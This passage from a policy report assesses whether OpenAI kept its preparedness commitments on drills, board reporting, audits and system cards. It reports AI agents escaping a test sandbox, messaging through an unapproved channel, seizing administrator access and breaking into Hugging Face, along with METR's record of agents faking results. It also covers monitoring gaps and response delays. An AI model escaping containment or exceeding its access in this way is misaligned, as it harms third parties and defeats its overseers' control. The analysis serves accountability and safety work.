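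Several organisations have since done work that a profession of evaluation auditors could build on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described methodology reviews as a distinct kind of outside assessment, and Homewood and colleagues have set out how outsiders could review compliance. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which version of the model they tested, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and leaked answers. OpenAI wrote the playbook for outsiders reporting their own tests, but an auditor could apply the same list to OpenAI's tests.

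METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Companies' use of auditors has lagged behind research on what auditors should do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, grades independent review of a company's evaluations separately from outside testing before release. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, partly because of its varied external testing. Yet the index found that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from developers, including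 OpenAI, limit outside testers' independence. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use", too late to warn of dangers from that use.

Anthropic's written commitments go further than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's safety framework with commitments to third-party audits, including outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures. But one reviewer for the institute's index found that Anthropic still had "no independent audit".

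## Whether safety drills were held

In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to hold safety drills, which are rehearsals of its response to a fast-moving emergency. It wanted staff to practise foreseeable scenarios and work out the right "default" responses in advance.

OpenAI also wanted the drills to test the company against "the pressures of our business or our culture". A company with sensible rules for stopping a dangerous model may still not follow them if a launch is a week away or junior staff are reluctant to interrupt a senior researcher's experiment. OpenAI was unusually frank in naming its own business as a source of risk. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz called this part of the launch announcement great in principle but "easy to ignore" if the company didn't mean it.

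### How a drill works

Nuclear plant operators practise emergencies in replicas of their control rooms. Companies preparing for cyberattacks often use a cheaper format, the tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a real attack talk through a hypothetical one.

A facilitator writes the scenario beforehand and keeps most of it secret. Participants usually play their own roles, such as head of security, lawyer or chief executive. At set times the facilitator reveals something new, perhaps that the first fix has failed, and the group has a few minutes to decide what to do without all the facts. Observers write down who made each decision, how long it took and where people disagreed about who was in charge. Afterwards the group agrees on a list of fixes, each with an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise shows whether they worked.

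*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by the research organisation RAND, describes similar exercises on AI emergencies. Participants had no agreed triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They were considering how governments should respond, but a company without clear triggers could lose time in the same way.

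The beta framework's second example, in which a new way to prompt models leads to a sudden forecast of critical cyber capability, would make a good scenario. A two-hour exercise might run as follows, with invented details:

| Time | What the facilitator reveals | What participants have to decide | Weakness it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | With the new prompts, an unfinished model can break into well-protected systems | Whether to ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for a fast-track review | Staff save the news for the monthly report |
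| 20 minutes | The SAG chair is on a flight, and training is still running | Who can pause the run | No deputy has the authority |
| 45 minutes | The launch is nine days away, and a rival has just released a similar model | Whether the launch date should affect the pause | Commercial pressure changes the decision |
| 70 minutes | Security staff want to lock down every copy of the model | Who loses access, and in what order | Nobody has a complete list of copies |
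| 100 minutes | A reporter calls about rumours of a pause | What to tell the board, the government and the public | The board learns of the problem from the press |

An exercise like this would also test the clause that lets leadership act without the SAG. If the chair could not be reached, the clause would allow the chief executive either to pause training immediately or to continue it.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might reach the critical level. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it planned to release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and confirmed the critical rating. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a critical model until it had specified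 adequate safeguards, but the framework didn't specify them itself. A safety drill would probably have exposed that gap while OpenAI still had plenty of time to fill it.

### The public record

There is no known public account of a safety drill at OpenAI between December 2023 and April 2025, the framework's beta period. This doesn't show that none was held, since OpenAI could have kept a drill internal, and a passing mention in a system card, a job advert or a former employee's interview would be easy to miss.

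OpenAI did not mention a drill on some occasions when it naturally could have. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), published seven weeks after the 18 December 2024 deadline for the first drill, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the past year gathering insights from "real-world testing, expert feedback, and emerging research". When it explained in April 2025 what it had learned from working with safety frameworks, it credited its work on threat models and new evaluations, as well as outside consultations and publications. Neither list includes drills, but both are short summaries and might have left out an uneventful one.

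The closest thing to a safety drill on record is the preparation for GPT-4o in spring 2024. The fallback plan to release an earlier version of the model is a good example of the default responses OpenAI wanted from its drills. But the Preparedness team's practice runs apparently rehearsed the testing, and there is no sign that the SAG or leadership practiced responding to a frightening result.

### Red-teaming as a replacement

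In item 10 of the change log to the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was deprioritising safety drills because it was turning to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. It did not say whether it had ever held a drill. The word "deprioritise" doesn't rule out occasional drills, but the new framework doesn't require any, so the verdict since April 2025 is "withdrawn".

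OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. A drill in December reveals little about the safeguards on a model released the following June, whereas continuous red-teaming can cover every new model and every change to its safeguards. Drills also take up the time of senior people, who may behave better in an exercise than they would with real money at stake.

But red-teaming and drills test different things. If red-teamers get past a safeguard, OpenAI learns that the safeguard is weak, but not whether the person with the authority to delay a launch would hear about the problem in time, or would delay a profitable launch because of it.

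The 2025 framework suggests some tests that involve people. These include measuring how quickly OpenAI's human monitoring teams detect and stop misuse, and how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak. Another test is whether people warned about an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) understand the warning and act before significant harm occurs. These are useful measures of the first line of response, but OpenAI offers them as examples and does not commit to them. They also don't cover the SAG and leadership, who would have to decide whether to abandon a training run or cancel a release.

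It is also debatable which approach is more durable. Red-teamers have to start again when a new model arrives with new safeguards, while a clear rule about who can stop an experiment overnight, and staff who are used to applying it, would carry over from one model to the next.

OpenAI kept the fast-track review in the 2025 framework but no longer promises to practise it. Under the review, the SAG chair is also supposed to coordinate an immediate reaction with leadership.

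### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had a real emergency. During internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

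In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives enough detail to reconstruct the response:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
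| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service, which had crashed | Responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

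OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came more than eleven days after they got back online. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had already ended the break-in by then, two days after detecting it. The headline is a little harsh, because OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link, so the delay came mainly from OpenAI's failure to notice what its models were doing.

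Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Responders may have needed some of that time to work out what the alert meant, and OpenAI's report gives no hour-by-hour account of their discussions.

On-call staff and incident responders made the early decisions. OpenAI doesn't name whoever approved restarting the tests on 7 July. Once it understood the scale of the problem, it brought in teams from across the company and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. The internal teams reported regularly to executive leadership. OpenAI doesn't mention the SAG in its account of this initial response, but later lists it among the bodies that reviewed the investigation and the fixes.

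Part of the failure was technical. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the monitors weren't running because the company had underestimated the model.

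The other part concerned people. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on. It published two versions of this admission on 26 August. In the technical report, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "should" instead of "could", which is more candid because it concedes that staff had enough information to act sooner.

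A drill might not have prevented the incident. One designed in 2024 would more likely have featured a stolen model or a biological threat than a group of agents leaving one another messages, and no drill would have fixed the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited. The incident also does not show whether OpenAI held drills under the beta framework, which had lapsed fifteen months earlier.

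The July break-in is, however, evidence against the idea that red-teaming can replace drills. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment beforehand. That work didn't prepare the on-call staff for their decision on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, or get the May observations to the people who needed them in July. Drills are designed to find these weaknesses. OpenAI also had trouble locating every copy of a model during the cleanup. It recorded all work with the research model's family as shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

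OpenAI handled another case that summer better. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Staff paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. So OpenAI was able to stop using a model when the people watching it recognised a problem.

### Incident response since the break-in

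OpenAI already had a written emergency plan when the agents escaped. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how severe an incident is, notifying the right teams, investigating and reporting to authorities. After an incident, the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The July break-in involved both a misbehaving model and a security breach, and OpenAI later concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories. Staff who had practised using both plans would have had a better chance of discovering this beforehand.

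The August documents contain more specific commitments. When monitors detect worrying behaviour, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should come within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

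The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is a sensible default. On 27 June, by contrast, staff traced an alert to a known test and let the test continue. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

Further measures followed in the autumn:

- In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
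- Later that month, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it published early guidelines on operating training runs and investigating misaligned models, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.
- In November OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. This is closer to red-teaming than to a drill.
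- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out its protections from training to release. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that research work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In July, the technical shutdown was a small part of the delay. Most of the delay occurred because people had not noticed the problem or did not think it was serious enough to stop the tests.

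OpenAI did not promise to rehearse any of these procedures with its staff in the May framework or in either of the August documents. The beta framework made the Preparedness team responsible for organising drills, but it is now less clear who would do so. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied that the team had been disbanded and described research leaders for separate risk areas, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

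## Whether the monthly reports reached leadership and the board

The beta framework required the Preparedness team to write a monthly report on catastrophic risk for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. OpenAI also promised that the board would receive "appropriate documentation" without having to ask for it, and that the board and staff would be able to see reports and decisions, with redactions where research was secret.

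The monthly report was especially important for the board because the team that ran the tests was to send it to the directors itself. Other cases reached them through the SAG's chair, whom leadership appointed. When the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). After that dispute, directors had good reason to want information that didn't come through the chief executive.

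OpenAI described the route slightly differently in its launch announcement. Cyber Daily quotes it as saying that the SAG, an internal committee, would review all reports and send them "concurrently" to leadership and the board. The committee would see each report first, but leadership still couldn't hold it back or see it before the board did.

### What a report was to contain

The framework lists the team's duties and requires the monthly report to bring the results together. Each report was therefore to cover:

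- the current risk ratings, with test results and information about misuse, red-teaming and outside threats;
- any new kind of catastrophic risk, and the case for tracking it;
- whether the definitions of low, medium, high and critical still made sense;
- forecasts of how the ratings might change, with early warnings where necessary;
- possible protective measures, including mitigations suggested by other teams.

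The reports were also supposed to include proposals to change the framework. If OpenAI followed that rule in 2025, it recorded the arguments for and against dropping the monthly report.

The beta's example of a model that rates "high" for persuasion shows which documents the process should have produced:

| Event | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on a newly trained model show high persuasion risk | Monthly report with the new rating and the evidence | SAG, leadership and board |
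| The SAG agrees with the rating and the proposed mitigations | The case, with reasons and a draft of next steps | Leadership, for a decision; board, for possible review |
| Leadership approves the plan | Record of the decision | Board and staff, with redactions |
| Further tests rate the mitigated model medium | Later monthly reports | SAG, leadership and board |
| An outside audit confirms the result | Audit trail | Board and staff, with redactions |

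In this example, the directors learn of the high rating before leadership approves a response, so they can ask questions while the plan can still change. They can use later reports to check whether the mitigations worked.

### Why so little is public

Everyone entitled to a monthly report either worked for OpenAI or sat on its board. About fifteen reports were due while the beta framework was in force, or fewer if OpenAI lengthened the interval. To establish whether the reports were delivered, an outsider would need a dated report, a board record, or a witness who either received the reports or expected them and never got them.

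There is evidence that the team's findings reached the SAG shortly before a model release. The SAG recommended GPT-4o's risk ratings, and the team warned the SAG before that launch that there would be little time to analyse the results. Neither fact shows that the SAG received reports in months without a launch, or that the board saw the same material.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The board created a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, five months after OpenAI adopted the beta framework. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts were also members, including Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

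This gave Madry regular contact with directors, who could question him in person. But Altman was there too, and as chief executive he was the default decision-maker under the framework, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI published the resulting recommendations on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and said it was adopting them. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair an independent committee with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman was no longer a member, and the announcement named no staff members.

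The September update contains the best public evidence that the board received regular reports. OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board would "continue to receive regular reports on technical assessments for current and future models", along with reports on monitoring after release. "Continue" implies that such reports had already begun, and "future models" suggests that they covered more than imminent launches. Regular reports of that scope sound a lot like the monthly reports described in the Preparedness Framework.

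"Regular" could mean monthly, quarterly or whenever OpenAI had a major launch. The company gave no dates and didn't say who wrote the reports. Its only specific example was that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for the o1 release.

The update also gave company leadership the job of briefing the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI promised that the committee would have "regular engagement" with its safety and security teams too, so the directors would still hear from the people who ran the tests. But an awkward result is easier to leave out of a conversation than out of a written report with a fixed list of contents.

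By February 2025, when OpenAI updated governments on its voluntary commitments, it was describing the SSC's job as oversight of "major model releases".

Kolter has said little about what the committee receives. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the committee could request delays until OpenAI had put certain mitigations in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential, and he did not say how often reports arrive. As of 10 September 2026, he had also not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

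Kolter's formal access has improved since the beta period. In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it restructure. Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. Under the California agreement, as O'Brien describes it, he can also attend every meeting of the for-profit's board and see the information that board gets about safety decisions. This access helps if the for-profit board is well informed, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone sends that board a regular assessment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Without its own staff, a committee of four directors depends heavily on what the company chooses to tell it.

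According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, joined it in September 2026. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the monthly reports don't count in OpenAI's favor, because nobody outside the company can verify them.

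The rating for the monthly report is "no public evidence". The September 2024 statement makes it likely that the board received something periodically, but not that it came every month or covered what the framework required. The promise to send the board documents is best rated "kept late or in part", because directors reviewed the assessment of o1 but OpenAI has not described a similar review for its other releases in that period.

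### What staff could see

In April 2025 a former OpenAI employee wrote to the AI newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for people inside the company. The former employee added, "I could never really tell what we had promised ..."

This is the most direct public testimony about the promise to make the reports and decisions visible to staff, and it counts against OpenAI. If staff could see them, an employee should have been able to look up whether the company had carried out a test or held a drill.

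This is still one anonymous person's account. Obsolete doesn't give the person's job or dates of employment, and the complaint covers safety procedures in general. The framework allowed redactions, and OpenAI could have put the documents somewhere few people knew about. The complaint about not knowing "what we had promised" is odd if it refers to the beta framework, which anyone could download. Perhaps the employee meant all the promises OpenAI had made in different places, which would be hard to keep track of.

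The account is too general to prove that OpenAI withheld the reports from staff, so the verdict is also "no public evidence". But the account makes it less likely that the promise worked as intended, because the reports do little to hold the company to account if interested staff can't find them.

### Testimony in the Musk trial

More former insiders testified in spring 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. On 7 May the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, and from a board member who had voted to fire Altman. Both suggested that the company wasn't properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

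Part of Campbell's testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to approve releases. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model in question did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and have safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

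Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave evidence by video the day before Campbell. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reports. The episode illustrates why a board might want to hear from the testers directly, because if the chief technology officer could get a false account of a safety decision, so could a director. It probably took place before the beta framework existed, and it doesn't show whether anyone sent the board monthly reports in 2024.

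The jury rejected Musk's suit later in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict neither confirms nor undermines the testimony about OpenAI's safety processes, because the jurors were not deciding whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework.

### Who was there to write the reports

The Preparedness team changed its leader twice during the beta period. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role who was "empowered at all". If that is right, his successors may have found it harder to get leadership to act on their reports, even if they wrote them all on time.

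Madry's move also weakened the team's link with the directors. He had joined the SSC as head of Preparedness less than two months earlier, and OpenAI did not list his successor when it announced the committee's new membership in September.

Candela left the role around late March 2025 to become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He announced this on LinkedIn about three weeks later, just before OpenAI replaced the framework. A spokesperson said that preparedness work was by then spread across several teams, and that the company had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Sandhini Agarwal had led that group for two months.

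None of this would have prevented the team from reporting. Roughly seven of the fifteen reports fell due under Madry and eight under Candela, so the team had a head for nearly the whole period. It is less clear whether it had one in the last weeks, because Obsolete names no new head of Preparedness.

The framework also promised to rotate the SAG's membership every year. If Agarwal was new to the post of chair in about February 2025, the change would fit that promise fairly well. But the framework treated the chair and the members separately, and OpenAI has not published a list of members, so there is no public evidence on whether the other members rotated.

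OpenAI has since hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, in February 2026, and changed the structure again. OpenAI and the *Financial Times* agree that senior staff now lead the work separately for each subject, but disagree about whether the company disbanded the team in July. The main worry in The Next Web's original article, which the outlet left unchanged below OpenAI's denial, is that "no single team now holds the whole picture". In its denial, OpenAI pointed out that the research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but didn't mention a head of preparedness.

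The beta framework required a monthly report that combined every category in one document, so this would have immediately raised the question of who would compile it. Jain could do it or ask somebody else to, but the current framework doesn't require such a report.

### Reports by release instead of by month

The 2025 framework has no monthly report. Staff instead compile a Capabilities Report before each covered deployment, and a Safeguards Report if the model's capabilities require one. Both go to the SAG.

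| | Beta framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| When a report is due | Monthly, unless the SAG chair, leadership or board changed the interval | Before each covered deployment |
| Who is to receive it | SAG, leadership and board | SAG, which makes recommendations to leadership |
| What directors get | Documents without asking, visibility into processes, and the right to demand more | Visibility into processes, and the right to demand more, through the SSC |
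| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | On request, a summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information |
| Forecasts | Part of the monthly report | Part of the SAG's longer-term recommendations, at no fixed interval |

Under the 2025 framework, the SSC "will be given visibility into processes". OpenAI used the same vague phrase about the full board in 2023, but it also promised then that directors would receive documents without needing to ask. The 2025 version dropped that stronger promise. Directors can still demand any report, but they first have to know that there is something to ask about.

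Staff access changed in the same way. An employee now has to request a summary, which requires knowing that an assessment exists and may draw attention to the employee. OpenAI also promised to track and investigate possible violations of the framework, including those that employees report. That is an improvement, but staff can't easily notice a violation if they can't see the full reports.

OpenAI did not mention the monthly report or the documents for the board in its list of 12 key changes. This report rates both promises as "withdrawn" since April 2025. The promise of internal visibility remains in a weaker form.

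There is a reasonable case for reporting with each release rather than every month. A report on a particular model arrives when somebody has to decide whether to release it, and readers are more likely to study it than yet another monthly update with no risk rated above medium. It also saves a small team from writing up months in which little has changed. OpenAI also releases models often. After it began publishing scorecards in August 2024, a new one came out about every six weeks, so the directors might not have received many fewer reports.

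But releases are unevenly spaced. Two of those scorecards came out two days apart, while o1 came 84 days after o1-preview. OpenAI published its first finding under the framework nearly five months after adopting it, and by then the team should have sent about four monthly reports. In a March or April 2024 report, the team could have told the board how much time it expected to have for testing GPT-4o, well before leadership's launch date left it a single week.

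A report tied to a launch also arrives when it is hardest to act on. Staff have prepared the product and leadership may have set a date, so a worrying result threatens a launch the company wants. A forecast that the next model will probably reach the high level is much easier to accept six months before launch, when the only consequence is more work on security.

The greatest loss is early warning of risks that aren't tied to a release. The beta's second example, a sudden forecast of critical cyber capability, involves no pending launch. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could still request a fast-track review or decide to assess a model during development, and the rules cover some agents that it uses only internally. But each route depends on somebody recognising that a finding is serious, whereas staff can use a monthly report to mention things they aren't yet sure about.

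The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests why a regular reporting schedule matters. An internal team had noticed something in late May that never registered with the leaders who needed it in July. Because the main model involved was not meant for release, no launch would have prompted a report on it. Under the old schedule, a monthly report would have been due in June. The team might have left the observation out, or readers might have missed its significance, but the report would have provided a regular route to the SAG, leadership and the board before the break-in.

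OpenAI could have used both systems. The Capabilities Reports would have supplied much of the material for a short monthly summary, and the beta framework already allowed the board to make the monthly reports less frequent if it found them too repetitive.

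## What OpenAI told the public about its tests and procedures

OpenAI promised to disclose much more about its findings on a model, such as a medium rating for persuasion in a system card, than about whether it followed its own procedures. Anyone checking the procedural promises mostly needs the second kind of information, such as a statement that OpenAI held a safety drill on a particular date.

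Two months before it published the beta framework, OpenAI said it would keep updating its assessment of its frontier models' risk levels. The first of the framework's five key elements included "indicating our current levels" of risk in a scorecard. OpenAI made no comparable promise to tell the public about drills, audits or monthly reports. In the launch announcement, it added only that it planned to share updates, which it did not specify.

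Even regular audits would not have shown whether the Preparedness team had sent its reports, because the auditors were to check test results and mitigations. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* suggested in December 2023 that "oversight of OpenAI's implementation" would be nice, and found no relevant commitment except the audit clause. Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* that the policy "relies upon honoring its spirit", but readers can't judge from test scores whether OpenAI did so.

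### How soon the results came out

The table compares release dates with system card dates for twelve launches.

| Model | Released | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day | None |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Same day | None |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day | None |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
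| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | No card of its own | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Same day | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | None |

OpenAI published eight of the twelve cards on time. The table includes the best-known exceptions and leaves out many routine releases, so OpenAI's overall on-time rate is probably higher than two in three.

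OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch. A system card published on launch day gives outsiders no chance to object before the release.

OpenAI's lists of system cards don't show the delays between a model's release and the publication of its card. In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI dated the GPT-4o card August 2024 but didn't mention that the model had been on sale since May.

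### Deep research and GPT-4.1

When OpenAI promised in its Paris update to publish a system card for deep research "before we expand access", some paying users already had the tool. Releasing it to a small group first is defensible, because this limits the harm from misuse and OpenAI can use what it learns to write a better card.

But the beta framework defined deployment broadly, as the "spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which includes a launch to paying subscribers. The delay also mattered more than it would have for a routine model, because deep research was the first model rated medium for cybersecurity.

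OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before it replaced the beta framework. It advertised large improvements over GPT-4o in coding and in following instructions, but published no safety report. When TechCrunch asked why, OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate system card.

Obsolete argued against this decision the next day. Publishing safety results at launch had become common practice, and before the 2023 UK summit OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. OpenAI had skipped this card because the model wasn't at the frontier, but Obsolete pointed out that it had also released deep research weeks before publishing that model's card, which described it as a frontier model.

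Obsolete also argued that OpenAI had committed to the practice at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That slightly overstates the commitment. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures, with exceptions for sensitive information. That clause sets no deadline and doesn't mention system cards.

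OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive. It had already tested and released o1 and GPT-4.5, and none of its published ratings was above medium. A less capable model would probably not have scored higher. The launch announcement had also limited the promise of regular testing to "all our frontier models". If GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, OpenAI broke no clear promise under the beta framework.

The reply is weak because OpenAI decides where the frontier is. A model can be worse than the best model overall but better at a particular task, such as coding, which is relevant to both cybersecurity and autonomy. The frontier also moves, so a company could release a series of models that each improve on last year's best without ever having to publish a card.

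OpenAI had also issued cards for products that weren't frontier models in this sense. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it published cards for "our frontier models and other significant launches", including the video generator Sora and the image generator in GPT-4o. It typically did so when a release advanced the frontier or brought "novel net-new risks". An image generator can meet the second condition by producing convincing fakes, so the policy is consistent. But readers had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 met neither condition.

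OpenAI could easily have settled the question by publishing a short note with GPT-4.1's ratings. It has since used a similar format for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, listing an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card on its *Deployment safety* page.

### The promise since April 2025

The 2025 framework contains a clearer promise about results. OpenAI undertakes to publish information for "major deployments", including:

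- the scope of the testing;
- the capability evaluations for each tracked category;
- the reasoning behind the decision to deploy;
- any other context that was decisive;
- the safeguards, if the model is beyond the high threshold.

OpenAI may redact or summarise this information, for instance to protect intellectual property. The third item requires OpenAI to explain a decision as well as report a score.

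OpenAI doesn't define "major" or set a deadline for publication. In its announcement the same day, OpenAI was more specific and tied publication to each frontier model release. The framework's internal rules cover more than either phrase, because they also apply to significant AI agents used only inside the company. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) therefore has to review some systems whose results OpenAI has not promised to publish. The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and OpenAI doesn't promise to announce those decisions.

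GPT-5.4 Pro is the main recent case where OpenAI may not have kept this promise. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its system card covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro. An analysis on the forum LessWrong argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. The headline of gentic.news' AI-generated summary of that analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), goes too far. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for Pro, but it may have tested the model privately.

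Seven weeks later, OpenAI openly addressed the issue in the GPT-5.5 card. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model with a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel while it answers. OpenAI generally treats the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the 2025 framework that its capability tests should use "the highest-capability tier of system settings". If customers can buy a stronger setting, results from the standard setting may understate what an attacker could do. OpenAI has to decide in advance which tests the stronger setting might affect, and it could be wrong.

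OpenAI did much better with GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capability in the unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. This gave the public 27 days' warning before the release, which is far more useful than a card on launch day. OpenAI published a longer account of the remaining risks on 1 September. On the day of release, it published the full card and its *Safety overview*, which confirms the critical rating and outlines new protections, such as stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints.

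### Three reports on OpenAI's own progress

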